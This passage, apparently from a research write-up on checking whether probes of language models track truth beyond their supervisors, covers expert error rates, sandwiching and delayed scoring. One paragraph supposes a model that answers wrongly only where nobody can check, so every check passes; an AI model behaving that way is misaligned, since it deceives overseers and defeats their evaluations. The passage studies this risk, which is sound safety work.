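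Experts also make mistakes. If they are wrong on a random 10% of the sampled questions, the probe is actually right on (0.70 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.20), or 75%, of those questions, and the gain is 6 points instead of 4.8. Random expert mistakes make a good probe look worse than it is, but a misconception that the experts share with the probe makes it look better.

### Questions no expert can judge

Expert checks cannot establish that a probe is right on questions no expert can judge. A probe that has learned to predict expert opinion will agree with the experts on every question they judge, however large the sample. If the experts are right on all of these questions, a probe that follows the truth will get the same result. The two probes give different answers only where experts would be wrong, and nobody can score those cases. This is the same identification problem that arises with the supervisor.

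The model might also behave differently on questions people can't check. Mallen and colleagues assume that it uses a truthful mechanism on questions people can check and may use another elsewhere. They note that a model could instead always use a mechanism that doesn't track the truth and gives wrong answers only where nobody can check. Every check on answerable questions would then succeed. Canavan and colleagues warn that without correct answers to compare against, a method's failure may go unnoticed until it causes serious harm.

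The closest available test is sandwiching, in which people with less expertise act as the supervisor and experts score the result. A researcher could train a probe on answers from first-year students, apply it to questions that only specialists can answer, and have specialists judge the cases where the probe and the students disagree. Success would show that the probe can be more accurate than its supervisor, but not that it can be more accurate than the specialists, whose knowledge is in the model's training data.

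Some questions that no expert can judge today will have answers later, when a forecast period ends or someone runs the experiment. Researchers can record the probe's answers now and score them once the true answers are known. A probe that has only learned expert opinion should do no better on these questions than the experts did. This test leaves out questions that are never answered, and the questions that are answered may not be typical of those.
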